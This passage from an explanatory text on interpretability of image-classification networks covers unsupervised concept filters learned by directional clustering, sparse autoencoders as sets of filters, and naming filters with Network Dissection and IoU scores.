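The 2024 loss only removed concepts that were present. If one reading was 2 above its threshold and another was 1 below, the algorithm lowered the first and left the second unchanged. Uncertainty Region Alignment also raises the second to its threshold, because the absence of a concept can be evidence too. For example, a picture without boats is less likely to show a harbour.

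The hypothesis is plausible but may not hold for every network. A classifier might have a default class that it predicts confidently whenever no concept stands out. In that case, the loss would pull the boundaries away from the points where the concepts are ambiguous.

The loss also works differently when there are as many filters as channels, because the boundaries then normally meet at a single point. A full shift would send every patch of every image to that point, and both versions would give the same shift. On real networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues got better results by moving each patch only a random 10 to 50% of the way. The altered codes then still differ between images, but they no longer reach the point of greatest ambiguity that motivates the method.

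### Balancing the objectives

Some of these losses conflict. Memberships close to 0 or 1 are easier to reach with long filters, for example, whereas the margin loss favours short ones. The earlier methods minimised a weighted sum of all losses, and finding good weights for each network takes many trials. The 2026 method minimises only the focal sparsity loss and the alignment loss, with weights of 2.6 and 0.25, and sets an upper limit for each of the others. For ResNet18, the limits are:

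- 0.8 for the maximum activation loss, which a patch in a single cluster meets with a membership of 0.57
- 5 for the average filter length
- 0.01 for the filter-signal orthogonality loss
- 0 for both cluster-size losses, so every cluster has to stay within the permitted range

The algorithm enforces the limits with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that increases the penalty on a limit for as long as the solution exceeds it. A researcher can then specify how wide the margins should be instead of guessing which weight will produce them.

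Training proceeds in four stages:

1. Learn perpendicular filters as in the 2024 method, but with the unconstrained alignment loss.
2. Let the filters take any angle, and add the focal sparsity loss and the limit on large clusters.
3. Compute a signal vector from each filter's readings.
4. Train filters, thresholds and signal vectors together, with the constrained alignment loss and the orthogonality loss.

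Doumanoglou and colleagues also evaluate a variant that uses the unconstrained alignment loss, drops the orthogonality loss, and computes signal vectors only after training. On real networks, this variant's detectors usually match annotated concepts slightly better, but the directions found by the constrained variant tend to influence predictions more.

### A test with known directions

With artificial data, which had three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions, Doumanoglou and colleagues could compare the learned directions with the true ones. Each image consisted of two patches with different concepts, and the pair of concepts determined its class. They generated 1,000 images for each of the three classes and trained a small network on them to 96% accuracy. They then gave the algorithm the embeddings and the network, but no concept labels.

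Each of the three learned detectors found exactly one concept, with an Intersection over Union (IoU) of 1.0 for that concept and 0 for the others. IoU is the number of patches that are both detected and labelled, divided by the number that are detected, labelled, or both. The signal vectors aligned perfectly with the true encoding directions.

The filters recovered the latent factors with an error of 0.06, roughly 4% of the factors' standard deviation (about 1.45). Without the orthogonality loss, the error was 0.31, or 21%, and the signal vectors were also less accurate.

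Some simpler methods would have failed to find the true directions in this test. Principal component analysis finds only perpendicular directions, and non-negative matrix factorisation finds only directions without negative entries, but the true directions weren't perpendicular and had some negative entries. Doumanoglou and colleagues argued this from theory and didn't run either method on the data.

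The learned filters were also perpendicular to both distractors. No loss required this, but the design of the data probably explains it. A concept's latent factor was at most 2.25 when the concept was absent and at least 2.75 when it was present, which left a gap of 0.5. The distractors ranged from 0 to 5, so a filter that let through more than a tenth of one distractor could not have separated all patches with the concept from those without it, making confident memberships impossible. Patches of real photographs can contain any amount of sky, so there may be no such gap and less pressure to cancel distractors.

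The researchers used data that fit the model and gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters, which nobody knows for a real network. The result shows that the losses can lead to the right answer when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines when they don't.

### A test on trained networks

Nobody knows the true encoding directions in a trained network, so Doumanoglou and colleagues measured how patch embeddings move when the image changes. They started with a photograph in which a detector finds its concept and used Deep Dream, a technique that adjusts pixels step by step, to increase the filter's reading at the positions where the concept appears. In one example, using a skyscraper detector this way produced an image with more skyscraper-like structures. They recorded the patch embeddings at those positions as the image changed, fitted a straight line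 through them, and compared the line's direction with the signal vector.

The test covered ResNet18, with 448 learned pairs, and EfficientNet-B0, with 1,120. For each network, it used 100 pairs drawn at random from those whose detectors matched an annotated concept with an IoU above 0.04. It used ten images per pair and 40 rounds of pixel changes per image.

About 90% of the cosines between signal vector and measured direction were above 0.7, whereas two random directions in 512 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1. When the researchers computed the signal vectors from all patches instead of only those in the cluster, the agreement was clearly worse. This supports using only positive patches for real images as well as artificial ones.

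The orthogonality loss made little difference here, and roughly 90% of the cosines exceeded 0.7 without it. In real networks, the filters were already close to perpendicular to the other signal vectors. The loss was typically about 0.1 without training on it and 0.02 with it. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the filters were already nearly perpendicular because random directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be. The fivefold improvement on the eight-dimensional data may therefore overstate how much the loss matters in practice.

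A vector whose cosine with the measured direction is 0.7 is still about 46 degrees away from it. A step along that vector moves the embedding about as far perpendicular to the measured direction as along it, which could affect an experiment meant to change only one concept.

The test also can't show that a filter reads a single concept, because both directions depend on the same filter. If a filter responds to a mixture of boats and water, Deep Dream will add both to the image and the signal vector will contain both, so the two directions would agree even though neither represents boats alone. The test does support the claim that the signal vector approximates how the network's code changes when the filter's reading increases.

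### Assumptions about real images

Using only positive patches removes the correlation that arises when concepts exclude one another, but not correlations among the positive patches, which Doumanoglou and colleagues assume to be absent. Suppose that, within the car cluster, each additional unit of car comes with 0.3 units of wheel on average. The signal vector for "car" is then s_car + 0.3s_wheel. The orthogonality loss makes this worse by pushing the wheel filter towards a right angle with that vector. An exact wheel filter would have an inner product of 0.3 with the vector, so training would move the filter away from the correct solution.

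Uncancelled distractors also distort the signal vector more when it is computed only from positive patches, because the concept varies less there. In the artificial data, a latent factor has a variance of about 2.1 over all patches but 0.42 within its cluster, while each distractor has a variance of about 2.1 in both. If a filter let through a tenth of one distractor, a signal vector computed from the cluster would contain about half a unit of that distractor's direction for each unit of the concept's, compared with a tenth of a unit over all patches. Restricting the formula to positive patches thus reduces the bias from other concepts but makes accurate filters more important.

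The sparsity criterion may make colours, textures and materials that appear on many kinds of object harder to find than objects and scenes. A patch of a red car's body should belong to at least two clusters, one for the object and one for the colour, but the sparsity loss is lower if it belongs to only one. On ResNet18, the 2026 method assigned each patch to about 1.3 clusters on average, compared with 2.25 when the researchers required perpendicular filters. Splitting one concept into several clusters that share few patches, for example by viewpoint, can also lower the loss.

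Methods that learn filters without labels still require choosing settings, and labels help with that choice. For the 2024 method, Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden's annotations to find good loss weights for ResNet18 and VGG16. They then applied the ResNet18 weights to a ResNet50 trained on videos of actions, without further tuning, and the method still outperformed its predecessor. In the 2026 method, however, lowering the limit on filter length from 5 to 4 on EfficientNet-B0 gave a 39% higher score for the variety of concepts found. Without annotations, a researcher would have had no direct way to discover that 4 was better.

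In the 2026 experiments, Doumanoglou and colleagues tested five convolutional networks but no vision transformers, which exchange information between patches through attention. They also never used more filters than the layer has channels, although a network may well represent more concepts than that. They see no technical obstacle to learning more filters, but more than 512 boundaries in a 512-dimensional space generally have no point in common. Uncertainty Region Alignment could then move patches close to the boundaries, but not onto all of them at once.

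## Sparse autoencoder encoders as sets of filters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns filters from unlabelled patch embeddings, but usually many more than the layer has dimensions. Researchers train it to rebuild each embedding from a few active units out of hundreds or thousands. Each unit's activation comes from an inner product with the embedding, so the SAE's encoder is a set of filters.

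### The encoder reads and the decoder writes

In the notation used so far, unit i computes the activation

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − c) − bᵢ)

and the SAE rebuilds the embedding as

x̂ = z₁ŝ₁ + z₂ŝ₂ + … + z_I ŝ_I + c

The first equation is the encoder. Each column wᵢ of its weight matrix is a filter with threshold bᵢ. The activation is the amount by which the filter's reading exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. Subtracting the shared bias c beforehand removes the filter's offset. The second equation is the decoder. Each column ŝᵢ of its weight matrix estimates an encoding direction.

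The SAE's encoder therefore holds the decoding directions, and its decoder holds the encoding directions. The names are reversed because "encoder" and "decoder" describe the SAE's own steps, from embedding to activations and back, rather than how the vision network stores a concept.

The decoder columns are closely related to the patterns of Haufe and colleagues. For fixed activations, the columns that minimise the squared reconstruction error are cov[x, z] cov[z]⁻¹, which is the full pattern formula with activations in place of readings. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, and cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason not to expect encoder columns to represent features cleanly.

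A unit's filter and encoding direction can point in very different directions. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one shared component to all encoding directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all filters. If the shared components are three times as long as the original vectors, each filter is about 84 degrees from its own encoding direction, while any two filters are only about 26 degrees apart. Given enough dimensions, the readings can still be accurate because the shared components barely interact.

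Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, define a feature as a unit's encoder and decoder vectors together, since the encoder vector determines when the unit activates and the decoder vector determines what it adds to the code. They studied language models, where they could compare each vector with the model's vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder vectors in early layers matched coherent groups of input words, but hardly any did after the first third of the network. The share of decoder vectors that matched coherent groups of predicted words rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. In Gemma-2, which uses the same word vectors for input and output, encoder and decoder matches followed similar patterns across layers.

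Liu and Deng also switched off individual units that coherently matched predicted words. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, this changed the associated word's score more than switching off a comparable unit did. The test supports their account of what units write, but not of what they read. Image encoders have no input vocabulary, so the comparison cannot be repeated on them.

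### From readings to activations

SAE designs differ mainly in how they turn readings into activations:

- ReLU subtracts the threshold, so a reading of 5 with a threshold of 2 becomes 3.
- JumpReLU keeps the whole reading if it reaches the threshold, so 5 stays 5.
- TopK keeps the K largest readings for each embedding and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK does the same across a whole batch, so some embeddings can have more active units than others.

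With TopK, a unit's activation also depends on the other units. A reading of 5 may be kept in one patch but set to zero in another, where K other units have higher readings. The readings before TopK are therefore better for comparing a concept's strength across patches.

### Rebuilding instead of clustering

Doumanoglou and colleagues present directional clustering as an alternative to methods that rely on reconstruction. The main differences are:

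| | Directional clustering | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main objective | Few cluster memberships per patch | Small error in rebuilding the embedding |
| Number of filters | At most one per dimension in the experiments | Usually several times the number of dimensions |
| What is sparse | Detector memberships between 0 and 1 | Activations, which have no upper limit |
| Encoding directions | Covariance with each filter's readings | Learned as decoder columns |
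| Network's later layers | Used in training | Not used |

A sparsity penalty can distort how strongly a concept appears to be present. Suppose that a patch contains only one concept, to degree α, and that its decoder column has length 1 and the right direction. A common loss adds λ times the sum of the activations to the squared error. With a single activation z, this is (α − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = α − λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept present to degree 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and one present to a degree below 0.5 gets zero, so the penalty hides faint instances. TopK and JumpReLU limit the number of active units instead, so they avoid this constant reduction.

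The reconstruction objective also treats all variation in the code alike, whether or not the network's prediction depends on it. The information an SAE fails to reconstruct can therefore affect predictions a great deal or very little. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on whole-image codes from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Replacing the original code with the SAE's output reduced accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 57% to between 31% and 39%, depending on the variant. With another version of CLIP, accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points, and on two other datasets the drop never exceeded 5 points.

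### Readings when concepts outnumber dimensions

With more concepts than dimensions, some readings must contain interference. For filter i, it is the sum of αⱼ(wᵢ·sⱼ) over all other concepts j, and thresholds can suppress some of it. Suppose that three concepts share a plane, with encoding directions 120 degrees apart:

s₁ = (1, 0), s₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and s₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose each filter equals its encoding direction, so that its inner product with each of the other two directions is −0.5. A patch that contains only concept 1, with α₁ = 4, then has readings of 4, −2 and −2. A threshold of zero removes both false readings and leaves the correct activations of 4, 0 and 0.

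With α₁ = 4 and α₂ = 2, the embedding is (3, 1.73) and the readings are 3, 0 and −3. The reading for concept 1 is too low, and the detector misses concept 2. A threshold can set the reading for an absent concept, such as concept 3, to zero, but it can't recover the reading for a present concept when interference has cancelled it.

Interference decreases with more dimensions and increases with more simultaneous concepts. The table gives approximate expected values for 8,192 concepts with random directions in 512 dimensions, again with filters equal to the encoding directions. Every present concept has a latent factor of 1.

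| Concepts present | Typical interference | Highest reading of an absent concept | Lowest reading of a present concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

With 12 concepts present, a threshold of about 0.67 usually separates present from absent. With 32, no threshold does.

Two recent results describe how many dimensions such a layer needs. Garg and colleagues require the filters to work for every combination of k concepts out of m. They prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant, and that no choice of filters works with far fewer. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change this rate. Vompa assumes random directions and requires only that the readings are accurate with high probability for any one combination. This takes on the order of k log m dimensions.

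The difference comes from how errors add up. In d dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 1/√d. If all k present concepts shift a reading the same way, the error is about k/√d, so keeping it constant when k doubles requires four times as many dimensions. If the signs of these shifts are random, much of the interference cancels and the error is about √(k/d), so doubling k requires only twice as many.

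Neither case describes photographs exactly, because their concepts don't occur together at random and a trained network's directions aren't random. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines a 32,000-unit SAE for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. During training, the SAE's directions moved away from the most nearly perpendicular arrangement possible. The codes were also partly dense. Both findings suggest more interference than an ideal arrangement would produce, although filters that differ from the encoding directions can cancel some of it.

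### The limits of a one-step encoder

In the three-concept example, the embedding contains enough information to recover both latent factors. Only one combination of at most two concepts, with positive amounts, produces (3, 1.73), and it is the correct one. But no single filter for concept 2 works for every patch. When concept 2 appears with concept 1, its filter must be perpendicular to s₁, which gives (0, 1.15), and when it appears with concept 3, the filter must be perpendicular to s₃, which gives (−1, 0.58). An SAE has only one fixed filter for concept 2, regardless of which other concept is present.

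O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this limit in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. When sparse concepts outnumber dimensions and at least two can be present at once, an encoder with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover all the latent factors, even where a slower method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the SAE uses one formula for all inputs instead of a separate search for each.

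An iterative encoder can narrow the gap by rebuilding the embedding from its first estimates, applying the filters to the remainder, and correcting the estimates. In the example, the first estimates for concepts 1 and 2 are 3 and 0, which leave a remainder of (0, 1.73). The second filter returns 1.5 for this remainder, so the estimates become 3 and 1.5. Two more corrections give 3.75 and 1.88, and further rounds approach the true values of 4 and 2.

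Vompa tested this idea on CLIP codes of pet photographs, with 32 active units. A one-step TopK encoder explained 70% of the variance. Four rounds of correction raised this to 75% and sixteen to 76%, about the same as a method that picks one unit at a time. With correction, replacing the original codes with the rebuilt ones increased the model's prediction error by roughly half as much. On a language model, the same corrections left the explained variance at 99.9%.

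Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better concept readings. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that, for a fixed number of active units, units that mix several concepts can give the most accurate reconstruction. Vompa's test on CLIP measured reconstruction and prediction error but didn't compare the units with labelled concepts.

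### SAEs trained on vision models

Researchers have trained SAEs on both patch embeddings and whole-image codes. *CFM* (2026) uses a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's patch embeddings. The units of a Matryoshka SAE form nested groups of increasing size, and each group rebuilds the embedding. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an SAE trained on DINOv2 codes from about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. At 261 codes per photograph, the SAE processed nearly 17 billion codes over 50 passes through the collection.

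*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared four SAE designs at six sizes on whole-image codes. The table shows how much these SAEs differ.

| Source | Vision model | Codes | Units | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CFM* | CLIP | Patches, 512 dimensions | 8,192 | 12 on average |
| *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* | DINOv2 | Patches and other positions | 32,000 | 5 |
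| Klotz and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | Whole images | 128 to 4,096 | 32 in three designs, variable in JumpReLU |

An SAE that works on patches produces one map per unit, like any other set of filters. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses the maps of an SAE trained on CLIP as coarse masks that show where each concept is. A whole-image SAE can show only that a concept is somewhere in the picture.

Klotz and colleagues tested the readings against human annotations of bird attributes, such as a striped breast, and of everyday objects. They treated a unit as detecting a concept whenever its activation was above zero, and scored it by F1, which is 1 only if the unit detects every instance and nothing else. Larger SAEs score better by chance because they have more units to choose from, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

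All four designs scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same codes with labels. The information was therefore linearly readable, but no unit had a filter that read it equally well. More units didn't reliably help. On CLIP codes of birds, the BatchTopK design did best with 512 units and the Matryoshka design with 256. In a separate test with 1,024 TopK units, scores for birds peaked at 16 to 32 active units and fell sharply beyond that.

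Klotz and colleagues also edited images, changing one attribute of a bird or removing one type of object from a scene, and checked whether the matching units switched on or off. This is a stronger test than agreement with the annotations, because a unit can match the label "sports ball" just by responding to tennis courts. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP codes of birds, agreement with the annotations grew as the number of units increased to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked with far fewer units and then dropped sharply. Units matched to attributes the edit was not meant to change also switched in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, though some of these switches may reflect imperfect edits.

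### Units that miss instances of their concept

An SAE unit can be right almost every time it activates and still miss many instances of its concept. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specialised unit takes over some of a general unit's cases. Suppose an owl patch contains "bird" to degree 3 and "owl" to degree 2, along perpendicular directions. Two separate units reconstruct it with activations of 3 and 2, a total of 5. A single unit whose decoder column points along the combination reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √13, or about 3.6, so the sparsity penalty favours the single unit.

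For this to work, the bird unit must not activate on owls. The filter w = s_bird − 1.5s_owl gives 3 − 3 = 0 on the owl patch and still reads other birds correctly. An exact filter for "bird" would be perpendicular to the owl direction, so in this case training has moved the filter away from the exact solution. A researcher who looked just at the images that most activate the unit would see only birds and might not notice that owls are missing.

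In feature splitting, several units each detect some cases of a concept, and no unit detects them all. To allow for both problems, Klotz and colleagues matched each concept to a group of up to three units and counted it as present if any of them was active. Groups consistently performed better than the best single unit. When the researchers allowed up to 20 units per bird attribute, half of the attributes needed no more than five. Combining units this way suits a concept divided into cases, such as owls and other birds. But if one unit detects stripes and another detects bellies, this method would wrongly count either alone as a striped belly.

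In patch-based SAEs, a unit's missed cases appear as holes in its map of the image. Mencattini and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 patches from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, and found units that covered only scattered parts of an object while other units covered the rest. They trace this partly to the training loss, which sums a separate term for each patch. Shuffling the patches of an image would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not favor units that cover a whole region. In TopK SAEs, the best unit for each class reached on average only 57.5% of the F1 score of a linear classifier trained with labels.

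Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, adds a penalty that encourages some of the units to have similar activations in neighbouring patches. It raised the figure to 65.4% but made reconstruction less accurate, especially for fine detail. The maps have fewer holes, but the encoder computes those units' activations from a patch's neighbours, without using the patch itself, so the activations are no longer readings of that patch's embedding.

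A hole in a unit's activation map can be informative rather than an error. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" units in DINOv2, which activate everywhere except on a particular object, and finds that image classification uses them. The gap in such a unit's map shows where the object is.

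## Naming the concept that a filter detects

Training a filter without labels doesn't reveal whether the patches it detects show boats, wet surfaces or nothing a person would recognise. To find out, researchers compare the regions the filter detects with people's annotations of the images, and name the filter after the best-matching annotation.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues devised this procedure, Network Dissection, to name single neurons, but it works for any filter's map of readings.

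The annotations come from Broden, which merges several earlier datasets. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. For each filter, the procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the map of readings for every image in Broden.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the readings exceed, counting all positions in all images.
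3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated masks by interpolating between neighbouring readings.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the mask of each concept.
6. Give the filter the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

In step 5, Network Dissection adds up the overlaps and the unions over all images before dividing. Suppose the collection has only three images, and we compare a filter with the annotations for "boat". The numbers are pixel counts.

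| Image | Detected | Annotated as boat | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Car park | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Lake | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The filter's IoU for "boat" is 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25. Averaging the separate scores of the three images (0.4, 0 and 0) would give 0.13, so the method gives more weight to images with large regions. If the filter's IoU is 0.12 for "water" and lower for all other concepts, the filter is named "boat" because that concept has the highest IoU.

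The sums leave out images with no labels in the concept's category. Otherwise, a filter would score lower for correctly detecting a boat in an image without object labels.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Two other scores help to interpret the cut-off. Precision is the share of detected pixels that belong to the concept, here 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5. Recall is the share of the concept's pixels that the filter detects, here 1,000 / 3,000 = 0.33. They determine the IoU:

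1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

In the example, this gives the correct value, 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. A filter with perfect precision reaches an IoU of 0.04 by finding 4% of the concept. If precision and recall are equal, each needs to be only about 0.08. A filter can therefore reach this IoU even when more than 90% of what it detects is something else.

The cutoff is lenient because even a good filter can have a low IoU. Each position in ResNet18's last grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. If a filter marks a strip of that width around a lamp post 8 pixels wide, its IoU is at most 0.25, however well it detects lamp posts. The fixed threshold also limits IoU. If sky fills 10% of all pixels and the filter marks only 0.5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel shows sky. A concept that filled more than 12.5% of the pixels could never pass the cutoff.

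Bau and colleagues chose the 0.04 cut-off to compare networks. They found that changing it affects how many neurons pass but not how the networks rank. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparisons, but passing it is weak evidence that a neuron's name is right.

They also asked people to judge the names. For each neuron of AlexNet, an older network, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, since Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

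### Scores for a whole set of filters

Doumanoglou and colleagues used Network Dissection to name the filters they had learned without labels. They replaced the 0.5% threshold with the one learned for each detector. They also chose each name on one part of Broden and computed its IoU on another, so a lucky match in the first part doesn't inflate the score. Their evaluation adds several measures:

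- Precision and recall, computed over patches and averaged over all detectors.
- Average precision, which depends on how a filter ranks the patches and not on its threshold.
- Coverage, the share of patches that at least one detector accepts.
- Redundancy, the average number of detectors that accept a patch.
- Total overlap, the sum of all the detectors' IoU scores.
- Variety, the same sum with only the best detector for each name.

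The paper defines the last two as integrals over every possible IoU cut-off, which gives the same numbers and avoids relying on 0.04.

Average precision is calculated by ranking the patches by their readings, from highest to lowest. It is the mean of the precision values at each patch that has the concept, where each value covers that patch and all those ranked above it. If the patches ranked 1, 2 and 6 have the concept, the values are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.83. This doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, although precision and recall do. A threshold just below rank 2 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while one just below rank 6 gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

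All of these measures except coverage and redundancy depend on Broden's names. Doumanoglou and colleagues also test whether a detector has a single meaning without relying on a name. They take the 100 images in which the detector is most confident, crop each to the detected area, and average the distances between pairs of the crops' CLIP codes. A small average means that CLIP encodes the crops similarly, even if Broden has no name for what they show. However, the measure covers only the most confident detections, so a detector could score well and still respond to unrelated things when it is less confident.

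### Results on five networks

The comparison covered five networks. ResNet18 was trained to classify scenes, ResNet50 to recognise actions in video, and the other three to classify ImageNet photographs. The rotation test by Bau and colleagues showed that single neurons are a hard baseline to beat.

The table compares the learned filters with an equal number of single neurons. The first number in each cell is for the learned filters, in the variant that constrains shifts to the signal vectors.

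| Network | Filters | Passed 0.04 | Distinct concepts | Precision | Coverage | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 407 / 414 | 269 / 204 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 86% / 49% | 1.3 / 1.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 267 / 223 | 137 / 70 | 0.73 / 0.56 | 85% / 51% | 1.6 / 5.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 853 / 833 | 243 / 138 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 93% / 63% | 4.0 / 10.3 |
| VGG16 | 512 | 367 / 312 | 85 / 90 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 85% / 58% | 1.4 / 2.1 |
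| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 1,449 / 1,134 | 289 / 205 | 0.72 / 0.47 | 88% / 50% | 2.8 / 11.2 |

On ResNet18, slightly fewer learned filters passed than neurons, but the filters covered about a third more concepts. Of the 269 names, 165 are scenes, 66 are objects, 22 are textures, and the remaining 16 are parts, materials and a single colour. No neuron in this layer got a colour name, which suggests that the sparsity objective is not why colours are so rare among the filters.

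The learned filters also did best on the CLIP measure for every network. On ResNet18, their average distance was 6.73, compared with 7.02 for neurons and 7.50 for principal component analysis (PCA).

On EfficientNet, only 21% of the filters passed, compared with 79% on ResNet18, and the mean IoU was 0.03, below the cut-off. PCA had a higher total overlap than the filters (48.0 against 37.0) but a lower variety score (3.1 against 19.0), because many of its detectors shared a few names. Four part names accounted for 80 of the 179 PCA detectors that passed.

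On VGG16, the learned filters only matched non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the codes as sums of a smaller number of non-negative components. With 448 filters, NMF had a precision of 0.62 and an average precision of 0.31, against 0.61 and 0.30 for the learned filters, and recall was 0.16 for both. The learned filters still had better CLIP distances, at 6.93 against 7.44 for NMF. At full size, the learned filters covered slightly fewer concepts than the neurons.

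On ResNet18, total overlap was also lower in the 2026 version of the method (50.3) than in the 2024 version with perpendicular filters (69.4), while variety rose from 31.5 to 37.0. Dropping the perpendicular constraint therefore produced more kinds of detector, but they matched their annotations less well on average.

Some of the advantage over neurons comes from the thresholds. Each learned detector has its own threshold, while neurons and NMF components use the 0.5% rule. With 2,048 neurons, that rule alone makes about 10.2 detectors accept each patch on average, close to the redundancy of 10.3 measured for Inception-v3. Redundancy is therefore weak evidence that neurons point in worse directions. On average precision, which compares directions more fairly, the learned filters scored 0.43 against 0.26 for neurons on ResNet50, but only 0.47 against 0.43 on ResNet18 and 0.30 against 0.29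 on VGG16.

### Direction and threshold

Doumanoglou and colleagues then trained supervised detectors for the names given to the ResNet18 filters, using the classifiers from *Interpretable Basis Decomposition*. They also tested two modifications of their own detectors. One merges all detectors with the same name and counts a patch as positive if any of them accepts it. The other keeps the filters but uses labels to choose the thresholds that give the best F1.

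| Detectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Learned without labels | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Same, merged by name | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Same, thresholds refitted | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

When an unsupervised detector marks a patch as containing its concept, it is right almost as often as a supervised one. But it misses four fifths of the patches that contain the concept, while the supervised detector misses two fifths.

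Refitting the thresholds more than doubles recall, so the original thresholds were too strict for the concepts the detectors were named after. The sparsity loss and the limit on cluster size both favor strict thresholds. Broden has about 63,000 images with 49 patches each, so the largest permitted cluster holds around 2% of the patches. If sky filled a tenth of the patches, one detector could find only about a fifth of the sky patches.

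The average precision stays at 0.47 because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the patches. The gap between 0.47 and 0.77 is therefore due to the directions. Refitting the thresholds raises F1 from 0.29 to 0.49, about half of the way to 0.68, and no choice of thresholds would close the rest of the gap.

The directions may still be good, because a filter can score poorly when its name is broader than what it detects. For example, a filter that ranks double beds perfectly gets a low average precision if it is named "bed" and most beds in Broden are single. Merging detectors tests this explanation, since several narrow detectors should together cover the broad concept. Merging raised recall to 0.35 and average precision to 0.53, so narrow detectors account for some of the gap but apparently not for most of it. The supervised classifiers also had an advantage, because their training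 labels came from the same kind of annotation as the test labels.

### How names mislead

A filter can detect something definite that has no name in the annotations. Bau and colleagues warn that such a filter gets a low score even if people would understand it at once. Doumanoglou and colleagues show EfficientNet filters with IoU scores below 0.04, many of which still consistently mark one kind of thing. Gaps in Broden may therefore explain part of that network's low pass rate, but they can't explain all of it, since VGG16 also learned from ImageNet and 72% of its filters passed.

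If the right word is missing, the filter may get the nearest available one. A person described one AlexNet neuron as a detector of "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". The algorithm labelled another neuron "chequered" where a person had written "windows". Network Dissection also keeps only the best name for each filter, which hides any second meaning. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

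Several detectors can also have the same name. The 407 ResNet18 detectors share 269 names, and on VGG16, 260 of the 367 detectors that passed share 14 part names. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, detectors with the same name mostly accept different patches, so they aren't copies. Two detectors named "grass", for example, may respond to different kinds of grass. But some detectors probably have the wrong name. Merging detectors lowered the variety score from 37.0 to 30.8, so the merged detectors often matched their concept less well than the best single one had. The weaker detectors must have added many false detections.

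A name with a low IoU deserves particular caution. The best match among the 1,197 names may still be poor, and a word such as "airplane" doesn't show that. When Doumanoglou and colleagues later tested which concepts influence a class, some seemed irrelevant to it. They list a misleading name as one possible explanation, and say a low IoU may be a sign of it. Their maps print the IoU beside the name, which at least lets readers judge how far to trust it.

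Concepts that occur together cause a different kind of error. Pixel masks help distinguish concepts that occupy different pixels, such as boats and water, even if they always appear in the same photographs, but not properties that share the same pixels, such as an object and its usual colour. Scene names can also be assigned wrongly because they apply to every pixel of an image. For example, a detector for kitchen cupboards could be named "kitchen" if cupboards rarely have labels of their own.

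### Names from vision-language models

Annotating pixels is slow, and a fixed list of names will always have gaps, so newer methods get names from models trained on both images and text. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match a neuron's activations to words from a list. In Describe-and-Dissect, from 2025, one model captions the image regions that most activate a neuron, and a language model condenses the captions into a name.

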